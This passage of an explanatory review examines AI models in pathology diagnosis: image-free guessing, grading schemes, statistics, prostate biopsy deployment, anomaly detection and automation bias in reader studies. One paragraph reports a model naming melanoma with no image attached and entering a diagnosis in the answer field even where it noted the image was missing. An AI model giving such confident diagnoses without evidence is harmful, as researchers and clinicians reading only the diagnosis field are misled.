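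In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, many of the same researchers gave 17 models a blank image, a whole lymph-node slide, or the area that experts had marked as cancer. Most of the models gave the same answers all three times. The team then trained a new model, PairSlide, on pairs of slides with opposite findings, such as one breast cancer with dead tissue and one without. The slides in each pair came from the same hospital and were paired with the same question, so the model could tell them apart only by looking at the tissue.

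The team tested PairSlide on questions that three general-purpose models had failed to guess without the slide. PairSlide scored 67.4% with the slides and 57.8% without them, a difference of almost ten points, compared with less than four for SlideChat. Training can evidently make a model use the slide more, but PairSlide still answered most of these questions correctly without it.

Stronger general-purpose models gain more from the image. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used questions from five public collections. Adding images raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 53.5% to 76.0% and GPT-5.4's from 46.9% to 68.1%. Random guessing would score 32.2%, so much of both models' scores still came from the wording of the questions.

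Specialised training can widen that gap between apparent and real ability by improving a model's guesses more than its use of the slides. On one of the five collections, the pathology model Patho-R1 outscored the general-purpose model it was built from by 11.5 points with the images and by 17.3 points without them.

How much the image helps also depends on the question. *PathoJev* (2026), which introduces a pathology model of the same name, reports results with and without images on eight collections. Removing the images lowered the model's score by 6.7 to 35.5 points on seven of them. On the eighth, a set of 90 questions that came with written patient histories, it answered 23 correctly with the images and 26 without. The three-question difference could easily be chance, but the images gave no visible benefit on the set that most resembles a referral.

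A short description of the patient can be enough for a model to give a diagnosis, even without an image. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three general-purpose models that an image was attached when there was none. When the message described the user as a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude Opus 4.7 named melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts. It declined every time when the message left out the description or said "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole". GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for every type of patient in the test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined.

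Melanoma is more common in older white men, and Vohra could not separate bias from knowledge of disease rates. Either way, the models had no image to base a diagnosis on. In 62 of its 94 answers, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. Researchers who copied only that field into a spreadsheet would not notice that an upload had failed.

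### What the rise to 43% supports

Hemotest's figures support Leman's conclusion that telling a model the organ and the clinical data can improve its answers, if the researchers kept the scans, model and scoring the same throughout. PathChat's results and the studies of pathologists make that conclusion more believable.

The figures do not show whether the text helped the model interpret the tissue or simply helped it guess. Suppose Hemotest had sent the referrals without the scans. Agreement of 10% would have meant that the images accounted for most of the 43%, while agreement of 40% would have meant that they added only three points. The 8% agreement from images alone does not show which explanation is right, because weak evidence from an image can become useful once the text has narrowed the choice to two or three diseases.

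The 30% figure has the same problem. If the most common diagnosis for each organ made up 30% of that organ's samples, a model could reach 30% by always giving that diagnosis.

The pathologist's reference diagnosis may also have depended on the referral. If so, a mistaken suspicion on the form could have misled both the pathologist and the model, which would have raised their agreement.

Hemotest could run the missing controls without preparing or scanning more slides. It could send the model each referral on its own, swap referrals between patients whose samples come from the same organ, and delete any suspected diagnosis from the referrals. Each request should start a new conversation so that the model can't use earlier information about the patient. Checking the 30% would take even less work, because without the scans, every sample from the same organ produces an identical request.

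## Scoring the answers and reading the percentages

Someone has to decide which of a model's answers match the reference diagnosis. RT gives Hemotest's percentages for answers that matched "fully or partially", but not the rule for counting a full or partial match. That rule can change the result considerably, because diagnoses are free text, and two people can describe the same disease in different words or agree on only part of the diagnosis.

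### Grading a free-text diagnosis

An exact match can use different words. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on 459 textbook cases of mouth and jaw disease. Two specialists in the field graded the answers and accepted different names for one condition, such as "lentigo simplex" and "oral melanotic macule". They also accepted either of two cysts that look identical with the ordinary stain. They ignored the location, because the images did not show it. With these rules, the specialists agreed every time on whether a diagnosis was right.

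The team also asked each model for a single diagnosis. Without that limit, a model could list five diseases and get credit for one of them.

A study like Hemotest's needs at least four grades:

- An exact match names the same disease and gets every required detail right.
- A partial match gets some of the diagnosis right, such as the type of cancer but not its grade.
- A harmless error names the wrong disease, but the patient's treatment would be the same. Confusing two benign skin growths that need no treatment is an example.
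- A harmful error would change the treatment, as when a model calls a melanoma a benign mole.

The weak point of this scale is the partial match, which can be harmless or dangerous. Suppose the reference diagnosis is "invasive adenocarcinoma of the colon, moderately differentiated". A grader could call all three of these invented answers partial matches:

| AI's answer | What it gets right | Likely effect on treatment |
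|---|---|---|
| Invasive adenocarcinoma of the colon, well differentiated | Organ, disease and invasion | Little or none |
| Adenoma of the colon with high-grade dysplasia | Organ and gland-forming growth | The patient may not get the operation they need, because an adenoma is not yet cancer |
| Adenocarcinoma that has spread to the colon from the stomach | Type of cancer and the organ sampled | The patient may get drugs for advanced stomach cancer instead of surgery that could cure them |

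Only the first answer is safe. Graders can avoid the problem by judging separately how much of the diagnosis matches the pathologist's and whether the difference would change the patient's care.

Radiology researchers have developed more detailed scoring systems. *RadMatch* (2026) grades each finding in a report as correct, partial, incorrect, missing or spurious. Under that system, the answer "adenocarcinoma of the colon" for the sample in *PathStream* would count as one correct finding and three missing ones. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) separates errors that would meaningfully change a clinical decision from harmless differences in wording.

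### Hiding the source of each answer

Graders should not know whether an answer came from a model or a doctor, or how much information the model had. A grader who expects clinical data to help may be more likely to accept a vague answer when the model had the referral. If a grader accepted ten such answers across Hemotest's 200 scans, agreement would rise from 38% to 43% without any improvement in the answers.

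To prevent this, researchers can copy every answer into the same short format, remove any mention of the referral, and mix the answers from all conditions in random order. They can add a second pathologist's diagnoses to the mix, which also provides a human score under the same rule. The grader needs to see the reference diagnosis but preferably should not have written it, because its writer may favour familiar phrasing.

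Studies often leave this step out. Nguyen and colleagues describe two independent graders but no attempt to hide which model had written each answer.

### How well software can grade

Grading thousands of reports by hand is slow, so developers often use software. The oldest methods count shared words. Chen, Meng and Su (2026) show in *PathGLS* that software can give high scores to badly wrong reports. They altered a description of a cyst so that it contradicted the original but kept most of its words. BLEU, which counts short word sequences that two texts share, still gave it 0.78 out of 1. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, gave 0.74 to a report that described the outer layer of the skin as "violet glass".

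The methods can also give very different scores for the same set of reports. One team in the REG 2025 competition scored 0.75 on ROUGE but only 0.09 on BLEU, although both measure shared wording. In the organisers' combined score, ROUGE and BLEU count for only 15% each, shared medical keywords for 40% and similarity of meaning for 30%.

Lee and colleagues found that reports on the prostate biopsy with a small cancer scored 0.97 for giving the wrong amount of tumour, about 0.73 for giving the wrong grade, and 0.4 for missing the cancer. That order is sensible, but the gaps are too small for an average to be safe to rely on. On these figures, one missed cancer lowers a model's average by about as much as two or three wrong grades.

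A language model can also do the grading. *LoC-Path* (2025) used one to split each report into separate claims and score each claim 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other language models, the rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.87. However, the models could all make the same mistake, one that a pathologist would notice.

PathGLS works without a reference diagnosis. It combines three scores:

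1. For grounding, the software picks out the medical terms in a report and looks for the part of the image that best fits each one. This counts for 40% of the total.
2. For logic, a language model checks whether the diagnosis contradicts the description of the tissue. The score depends on the worst contradictions, so that many harmless sentences cannot hide one serious error. This counts for 30%.
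3. For stability, the AI model under test writes the report again after the researchers change the colours of the image, and again after they add a false patient history. The less the report changes, the higher the score. This counts for the remaining 30%.

Chen and colleagues compared the result with an expert-defined ranking of errors. The correlation was 0.71 for PathGLS and 0.39 for Gemini 3.0 Pro acting as a grader, where 1 would mean the order matched perfectly. When they inserted invented visual details into reports, PathGLS's grounding score fell by 40% and BERTScore by about 2%. The score from RadGraph, an older tool that compares medical terms with a reference report, fell by 39%. Since PathGLS and RadGraph were about equally sensitive to invented details, PathGLS's main advantage is that it needs no reference report.

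PathGLS could help a laboratory find suspicious reports, but it could not have produced Hemotest's percentages, because a wrong diagnosis can fit the visible features, contain no contradiction and stay the same every time. The stability score can also penalise a model for changing its answer when the patient's history changes, which is sometimes the correct response.

People can grade the answers in a study of 200 scans. Three conditions and two models would produce 1,200 short answers, which would take about 20 hours to grade at a minute each.

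### How precise the percentages are

Even with perfect grading, a different set of 200 scans would give somewhat different percentages. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times with new scans and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson method works well for percentages, including those near 0 or 100. For an observed share p in n independent cases, the interval is:

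[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If Hemotest tested 200 unrelated cases under all three conditions, the results are:

| Information supplied | Matches | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 16 | 8% | 5–13% |
| Image and organ | 60 | 30% | 24–37% |
| Image and clinical data | 86 | 43% | 36–50% |

This precision is normal for a study of that size. *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology* (Lu, Cheng and Gopalan, 2026) reports an interval of 69.2% to 80.8% for a model that answered 75.5% of 208 image questions correctly.

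Repeated scans of the same slide make the intervals wider, because the second and third scans add little new information about how the model handles other patients. If the 200 scans came from about 67 slides scanned three times each, and all three scans of a slide always gave the same result, the interval for 43% would be about 32% to 55%. Since scanners can change a model's answer, the interval's width would probably lie between that and the width for 200 independent scans. With three scans per slide, the effective number of cases is about 200 ÷ (1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between results for the same slide. If r is 0.5, the 200 scans are equivalent to about 100 independent cases and the interval is 34% to 53%.

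The intervals reflect only the role of chance in which cases entered the study. They do not account for lenient grading, a wrong reference diagnosis or an unusual choice of cases, any of which could shift the percentages by more than the width of the interval.

### Which answers changed

If Hemotest used the same scans each time, the right way to compare 30% with 43% is to count how many scans gained a match and how many lost one. The intervals for the two percentages overlap slightly, but that doesn't show that the clinical data made no real difference. Matches rose from 60 to 86. Many combinations of gains and losses would produce that net gain of 26, and the table shows two of them.

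| Result after adding clinical data | Mostly gains | Gains and many losses |
|---|---|---|
| Matched before and after | 50 | 16 |
| Gained a match | 36 | 70 |
| Lost a match | 10 | 44 |
| Never matched | 104 | 70 |
| McNemar's chi-squared | 14.7 | 5.9 |

McNemar's test ignores the scans whose result stayed the same. If the clinical data had no overall effect, gains and losses would be about equally common. The test measures how far they are from equal:

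chi-squared = (gains − losses)² ÷ (gains + losses)

Squaring the difference between gains and losses and dividing by their total gives 14.7 for 36 gains and 10 losses (26² ÷ 46), and 5.9 for 70 gains and 44 losses (26² ÷ 114). Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.01% of the time in the first case and 1.5% in the second, so the improvement would probably be real either way.

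However, the two patterns would imply very different models. In the first, the model kept 50 of its 60 original matches and added new ones. In the second, it kept only 16, fewer than the 26 or so expected if the two sets of results were unrelated. In that case, the clinical data would have helped on average while leading the model away from most of the diagnoses it had previously got right.

Some changes could also be random. When Nguyen and colleagues entered 92 cases twice with the same images and instructions, GPT-4o gave the same diagnosis both times in 53 cases, and o3 did so in 37.

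If the 200 scans were independent, the rise from 30% to 43% would pass McNemar's test whatever the pattern of gains and losses. Chi-squared would be 4.6 even if the model lost all 60 original matches and gained 86 new ones. But if the scans came from 67 slides, and the three scans of each slide always gave the same result, every chi-squared value would be about a third as large. The first pattern would still pass, at 4.9, but the second would fail, at 2.0.

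Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, asked six general-purpose models whether 58 breast images were benign or malignant. The models saw each image five times alone and five times with a map of its cell nuclei. With the map, 42 of ChatGPT 5.3's right answers became wrong and 11 of its wrong answers became right.

The usual formula gives 18.1 for those 53 changes, but it assumes that the five answers about each image are independent cases, which they are not. When Güler and colleagues used only the most frequent answer for each image, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

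### Missed cancers

Overall agreement gives all mistakes equal weight. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a biopsy contains cancer, a table of counts separates missed cancers from false alarms. These invented figures are for 200 biopsies, 20 of which contain cancer according to the pathologist.

| | Pathologist: cancer | Pathologist: no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI: cancer | 10 | 5 |
| AI: no cancer | 10 | 175 |

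Four measures come from this table:

- Overall agreement is the share of all biopsies with the same answer: (10 + 175) ÷ 200, or 92.5%.
- Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the AI detects: 10 ÷ 20, or 50%.
- Specificity is the share of cancer-free biopsies that it correctly calls cancer-free: 175 ÷ 180, or 97%.
- Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce: (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

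The expected agreement depends on how often the AI and the pathologist give each answer. Here the AI reports cancer in 15 biopsies and the pathologist in 20, so they would agree by chance on 84% of the biopsies. Kappa is (0.925 − 0.84) ÷ 0.16, or 0.53.

This AI agrees with the pathologist 92.5% of the time but misses half the cancers. Another tool could have the same overall agreement with one missed cancer and 14 false alarms, which would give it a sensitivity of 95%. A program that always answered "no cancer" would reach 90% agreement with a sensitivity of 0% and a kappa of 0.

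Real models differ in the same way. In the breast study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 55% of the images and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 64%, judged by their most frequent answers. Haiku detected only seven of the 26 cancers, while Sonnet detected all 26 but also called 21 of the 32 benign images malignant.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. Grok 4.2 called almost every image malignant, so its repeated answers were very consistent, yet the kappa between its runs was slightly below zero. Researchers should publish the counts so that readers can see why a kappa is low.

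Hemotest's 43% doesn't show which kinds of errors the model made. The remaining 57% could be mainly cancers given the wrong subtype, or it could include many cancers that the model called benign. The researchers could find out by sorting the existing answers into benign and malignant and counting the missed cancers.

### Why 43% and 95% are not comparable

The 43% score is hard to compare with the scores above 90% that single-task tools often get, because such a tool may only have to choose between two answers, while a model that names any disease in any organ has hundreds of possibilities. Random guessing would be right half the time with two equally common answers and 0.5% of the time with 200.

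The percentage correct also depends on how common the disease is. If 5% of biopsies contain cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right 95% of the time but has a kappa of 0. A model that names the exact disease in 43% of cases, when chance agreement is 3%, has a kappa of 0.41, so a lower percentage can reflect more diagnostic ability.

A model that calls a lung adenocarcinoma a squamous cell carcinoma has named the wrong disease but correctly detected cancer, which is the easier task. A model could therefore score 43% for exact diagnoses and much higher for detecting cancer.

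A doctor's score on the same task is a better benchmark. In the study of mouth and jaw disease, o3 named the right disease in 31.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 18.7%. A general pathologist who tried 92 of the cases scored 28.3%. The pathologist was not a specialist in the field and had only textbook images, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary practice. But it shows that a low percentage on free-text diagnosis can be close to what a qualified person achieves with the same material.

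### What a report should state

Researchers have agreed on lists of details that a study should publish. The main one for diagnostic tests is STARD, whose general version was last updated in 2015. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* explains that the 2015 version did not deal with the problems AI raises. An AI version followed in September 2025. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025) lists it as applying to a whole study report.

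Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) present a newer standard for models that generate text in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*. Fifty-seven contributors from 17 countries, most of them working in radiology, developed its 44 items. Mese and colleagues recommend using REFINE alongside the older guidelines, which cover matters such as study design and the reference diagnosis but contain little about instructions to the model or random variation in its answers. Nobody outside the group formally tested the checklist before its release.

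Following a checklist lets others find a study's weaknesses, though it does not make the study sound. The essential details for a comparison like Hemotest's fit in a short list. It draws on both standards and adds blinding and paired counts, which REFINE's instructions do not specifically request.

- Cases: how the researchers chose them, and the number of patients, slides and scans
- Reference diagnosis: who made it, and from what material
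- Model: its name, version, settings and dates of use
- Input: the images, the full instructions and the exact clinical data
- Repeats: the number of runs per case, and which answer counted
- Grading: the written rule, the graders' qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew the source of each answer
- Results: counts of exact matches, partial matches, harmless errors and harmful errors, with missed cancers listed separately
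- Comparisons: confidence intervals, and the number of cases that gained or lost a match between conditions
- Human benchmark: the score of a second pathologist who had the same information

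## Deciding what the AI may do and how a doctor checks it

Once researchers know how often a model is right, a laboratory has to decide what to let it do, because accuracy that is good enough for one job can be dangerous in another. Leman would let AI suggest possibilities and leave every decision to a doctor. Some hospitals have already given it larger roles, and recent experiments have tested how well doctors catch its mistakes.

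### Five possible roles

The table starts with the role that requires the least trust in the software.

| Role | Most important error | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting further diagnoses | A plausible wrong idea that the doctor adopts or spends time ruling out | The number of suggestions that were both right and new to the doctor, and the cost of checking the rest |
| Reading each case after the doctor | A cancer that both miss | Doctors' diagnoses before and after seeing the AI's answer, compared with a reliable reference |
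| Sorting the queue | An urgent case placed at the bottom | Waiting times for patients with serious disease, with and without sorting |
| Drafting the report | A fluent error or omission that the doctor signs | Errors in signed reports, with and without drafts |
| Signing out some cases without a doctor | A serious disease reported as normal | A very low miss rate in thousands of consecutive cases, including rare diseases, at the laboratory that will use it |

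A model with a modest score can still be useful for suggesting diagnoses if it tends to be right when the doctor is wrong. But a model with 43% agreement disagrees with the pathologist on 114 of 200 scans. If it were right on four of those, the doctor would have to investigate about 28 disagreements for each useful one.

Using the AI to sort the queue mainly risks delay, as long as a doctor reads every case with equal care. Having it draft reports is riskier because the doctor sees the AI's answer first and may never form an independent one. A well-written draft can also make an overconfident diagnosis harder to notice, and overconfidence was a common fault among the models in the REG 2025 competition.

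### Prostate biopsies in three English hospitals

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a pathology tool in everyday use. It covers ARTICULATE PRO, a study in which 11 specialist pathologists at hospitals in Oxford, Bristol and Coventry used Paige Prostate, a commercial single-task tool. The tool marks each slide as suspicious or not, points to the most suspicious spot and suggests a grade. Over about two years from June 2022, the study collected 1,613 cases, and the pathologists used the tool in 1,049 of them.

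The hospitals introduced it in stages:

1. Pathologists diagnosed 564 cases as usual, without AI.
2. They tried the tool on 59 pilot cases.
3. For 386 cases at two of the hospitals, they locked their own report and only then opened the AI's answer. If the two differed in a way that mattered under the study's rules, the pathologist ordered an extra stain or asked a colleague before issuing the report.
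4. For 604 cases, they could look at the AI's answer at any time.

In the third stage, 21 of the 386 reports changed (5.4%). Nineteen of the changes were to the cancer's grade. A panel at each hospital judged that five of the changes (1.3% of reports) could have affected the patient's care. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 3%. One of the five patients had a tiny cancer in a biopsy that the pathologist had been about to report as benign, and then began regular monitoring.

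The AI was often wrong about the grade too. Browning and colleagues list 19 grading changes, and the AI's grade became the final one in only nine of them. In two cases the pathologist had chosen grade group 3, the AI suggested 4, and the final grade was 2.

The tool therefore helped partly by sending cases to a colleague. The study's rules led to an extra check in 142 cases, or about seven checks for each changed report and 28 for each change that might have affected care. The study had no comparison group in which colleagues rechecked similar cases without the AI, so any second opinion might have led to some of these changes. It also had no expert panel to establish whether each change was an improvement.

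On its own, the software missed 11 of the 321 cases in the third stage whose final diagnosis was cancer or a suspicious area. Two were cancers, and the other nine were areas too small or unclear to prove cancer, which the developers had not trained the software to recognise as a separate category. In the fourth stage it missed six of 477, all in that same category. But a pathologist who could see the software's answer made the final diagnosis, so these figures would not include a cancer that both missed.

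The hospitals' work changed more than their diagnoses did. The table compares the first stage with the last.

| Hospital | Cases needing extra stains, without AI | Cases needing extra stains, with AI | Adjusted change in average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% | 30.1 hours shorter |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% | 6.4 hours longer |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% | 28.9 hours shorter |

The fall in extra stains was statistically significant at all three hospitals, but the change in reporting time was significant only at hospital A, which had built the tool into its laboratory system. At hospital B, a second pathologist routinely reads every case before the team meeting, which largely determines the reporting time. *Reducing the workload of medical diagnosis through artificial intelligence* (2025) cites an earlier study of AI-assisted prostate grading that found 21% fewer requests for extra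 stains and 39% fewer for second opinions.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because anything else that changed at a hospital over the two years could have contributed to the results. The public registry ISRCTN lists the study as a service evaluation, not a clinical trial. Using fewer stains is a benefit only if the omitted ones were unnecessary, and the researchers did not follow patients long enough to find out. Paige, the manufacturer, helped design the study and write the paper but took no part in the analysis.

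The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes a tool that specialists used while still reviewing every case. The headline is fair only for that use, because the study did not test the tool working alone.

Research on breast screening has come closer to measuring what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which can mean that screening missed something, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

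### Finding diseases that the software never learned

Paige Prostate looks for one disease in one organ, but biopsies from the stomach and bowel can contain many diseases, most of them uncommon. According to *AI in medicine*, a statement from LMU Munich, the ten most common findings make up about 90% of such cases, while the other 10% include 56 different conditions, many of them cancers. A tool that knew only the common findings could be right in about 90% of cases and still miss the patients in most danger.

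Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, tried to solve this by teaching software what ordinary biopsies look like and having it flag everything else. Their best method worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected slides with common findings from the stomach or colon, including normal tissue and common diseases.
2. They added slides from other organs, such as the kidney and liver, to stand in for unusual tissue.
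3. The software learned to tell small patches of the two groups apart. It never saw the rare stomach and bowel diseases during training.
4. For a new slide, it gave every patch a score for strangeness and averaged the highest 10% to score the whole slide.

The team used 5,423 slides from hospitals in Berlin and Munich. The AUC for separating unusual slides from ordinary ones was 95.0% for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. On Munich slides from a different scanner, it was 94.5% and 85.9%. Cancers were the easiest group to detect, even though they included lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread from elsewhere.

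The software failed to recognise pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration of the colon, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that appears as a thin, fuzzy line on the surface of the colon's cells. The researchers also had difficulty with two forms of colitis that cause very subtle changes. Pathologists usually need special stains to diagnose the infection and these forms of colitis, so missing them on an ordinary slide is understandable, but a patient with chronic diarrhoea would still go without an explanation.

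Dippel and colleagues also calculated how many cases the software could set aside as ordinary, which depends on how many unusual cases a laboratory is willing to miss.

| Unusual cases the software must flag | Stomach cases set aside | Colon cases set aside | Colon, without the two missed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

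The 100% row is less safe than it looks, because the researchers set the cut-off on the same Berlin slides that they used to calculate the percentages, so it fitted those slides perfectly. They also had only 200 unusual slides in total, and even if the software missed none of 200 in a fresh test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Setting a case aside as ordinary also doesn't complete the diagnosis, because common findings include diseases such as chronic gastritis, which another tool or a doctor would have to identify.

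The method looks promising for sorting the queue. A doctor would still see every slide, starting with the strange ones, and the software can mark the area that looks unusual.

### How a reader study tests the doctor's check

The rule that a doctor must check every answer assumes that doctors notice when the answer is wrong. A reader study can test this by having doctors diagnose the same cases with and without AI. In each reading, researchers look for four results:

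- The doctor was wrong alone, and correct advice led to the right diagnosis.
- The doctor was right alone, and wrong advice led to a wrong diagnosis.
- The advice was wrong, and the doctor rejected it and gave the right diagnosis.
- The doctor and the AI were both wrong, so the check failed to help.

The second result is the clearest sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide this bias, because ten wrong diagnoses corrected and five correct ones changed to wrong ones appear only as a net gain of five.

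The order of the readings affects what a study can show. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), each pathologist started with or without AI at random, then read the same slides the other way at least two weeks later, under new file names. In *DeepLNM* (2026), a study of bowel cancer, all seven pathologists read the slides without AI first, so familiarity with the slides could have improved their second reading. In *Development of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system* (2026), which tested a gastric biopsy tool, pathologists recorded a diagnosis and then immediately reconsidered it with the AI's answer. This shows exactly what changed after the advice, but pathologists may be harder to persuade once they have committed to a diagnosis.

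Small studies can also give flattering results. *Artificial intelligence-powered copilots for precision diagnosis and surgical assessment* (2025) is a prospective study in which nine pathologists classified how bowel cancers had grown in the liver. With AI, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 94.7% for junior pathologists and from 93.9% to 100% for senior ones, and the time per case fell from about ten seconds to six or seven. But the study had only 30 cases and two categories, so the perfect score does not show how the senior pathologists would handle misleading advice.

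### When wrong advice overturned a right diagnosis

Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues looked for this directly by having eight French pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies and classify each as normal, mildly abnormal, severely abnormal or invasive cancer. The AI provided its own classification, a confidence score and a coloured map of the areas that led to that classification.

The advice helped overall. With it, the pathologists detected 88.8% of the invasive cancers, up from 82.7%. Across 312 readings of cancer slides, that means they missed the cancer 35 times instead of about 54. They also agreed with each other more often.

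In 19 of the 35 misses, the AI was also wrong. These misses came from only six slides, which had crushed or badly angled tissue or an unusual pattern, such as cancer growing beneath a normal surface. In five of the 312 readings (1.6%), the pathologist had found the cancer without AI and then missed it with AI. The AI helped to find far more cancers than that, but each of these five misses could delay treatment of an aggressive disease.

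The software had displayed a low confidence score for all six slides, but the less experienced pathologists followed its answer, sometimes reporting normal or mildly abnormal tissue. Two head and neck specialists also missed cancers but chose "severely abnormal", which would do less harm because doctors treat that diagnosis more seriously. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for uncertain answers but did not test one.

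Pathologists correctly disagreed with the AI in roughly 90 of the 920 readings. They disagreed with it in 32% of readings and were right in about 30% of those cases. The AI misread three severely abnormal slides as cancer, and the pathologists corrected all three, even though the AI had been highly confident about two of them.

A second experiment produced a less favourable balance. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it rightly placed the percentage above or below 25%, the minimum for one common test.

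In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, the experts followed the AI in moving their estimate across the 25% line. This corrected an error 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. Yet their estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, for example, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results are possible because a doctor's estimates can get closer to the truth on most images and still move to the wrong side of 25% on a few.

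The 38 overturned answers are about 7% of all readings. They would be a larger share of the readings with wrong advice, because the AI was accurate on roughly half of the images. But the experts never repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 might have changed anyway, because people often give a different estimate two weeks later.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a mammogram experiment that shows how large the effect can be when researchers count only cases with wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Long experience therefore gave only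 partial protection. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and the error rate was high, so these figures are not estimates of what happens in a clinic.

Average accuracy is a weak test of safety for the same reason. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of people reading X-rays, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8. With effects of that size, the advice would have to be wrong almost three-quarters of the time before average accuracy fell.

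### The order of reading, time pressure and false alarms

A laboratory can show the AI's answer before or after the doctor reaches a diagnosis. If the answer comes first, it can act as an anchor, a starting point that people don't move far enough away from. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, and the estimate has crossed the 25% threshold. Using a related measure, Rosbach and colleagues found an average close to 0.5, so the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. They relied on it somewhat less when it was inaccurate, but it still influenced them.

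Half the images in that experiment came with a ten-second countdown. Each half had 19 overturned answers, but those given under the countdown were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also relied more on the AI when time was short. With only 38 overturned answers, the difference in the size of the errors is suggestive at best. The countdown is also artificial, since a pathologist's time pressure usually comes from a long list of cases.

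More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in an AI-assisted diagnosis is poor evidence that the doctor has checked it.

Having doctors lock in a diagnosis before they open the AI's answer protects their independent judgement but takes time. The third English hospital completed only 11 cases this way, then abandoned the stage because the data entry and mandatory checks took too long. Most of the time saved in ARTICULATE PRO came from letting pathologists see the AI's answer from the start. None of these experiments randomly assigned pathologists to see the answer first or last, so it remains uncertain how the order affects missed cancers.

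Even a locked first diagnosis may not be fully independent of the AI. In the case of the tiny prostate cancer, the pathologist had noticed the spot, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing that the AI would look next, the pathologist recorded the spot as benign and waited to see whether the tool would flag it. Without AI, the pathologist would have ordered the stain. The study therefore counted the cancer as an AI correction, although ordinary practice would probably have found it.

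False alarms also matter, especially where the disease is rare. About three-quarters of the English patients had cancer, so few of their biopsies could produce a false alarm. In the last stage, the tool raised false alarms in 13 of 127 cases that ended with a benign diagnosis, or about 10%. At that rate, a laboratory where 5% of biopsies contain cancer would see about 95 false alarms and 50 cancers in every 1,000 biopsies. Each false alarm could lead to another stain or opinion, and doctors who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing them.

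### Whether a doctor should check everything

There are good reasons for Leman's rule. Dippel and colleagues argue that doctors currently have to confirm every slide because a tool can miss diseases that were absent from its training. A doctor who is unsure can also order another stain or call the surgeon. In the French experiment, pathologists with AI had a detection rate of 88.8%, higher than pathologists alone or the AI alone (84.6%), so removing the doctor would have meant more missed cancers.

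Supporters of autonomy for narrow tasks can answer that where pathologists are scarce, the alternative to a machine's diagnosis today may be a doctor's in several weeks, or none at all. Doctors also make mistakes, in 0.1% to 10% of cases according to the studies that Dippel and colleagues cite. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026), a prostate tool identified all 109 slides with cancer, while the consensus of 11 pathologists missed two. The pathologists did slightly better on the 41 benign slides, classifying 39 correctly compared with the tool's 38.

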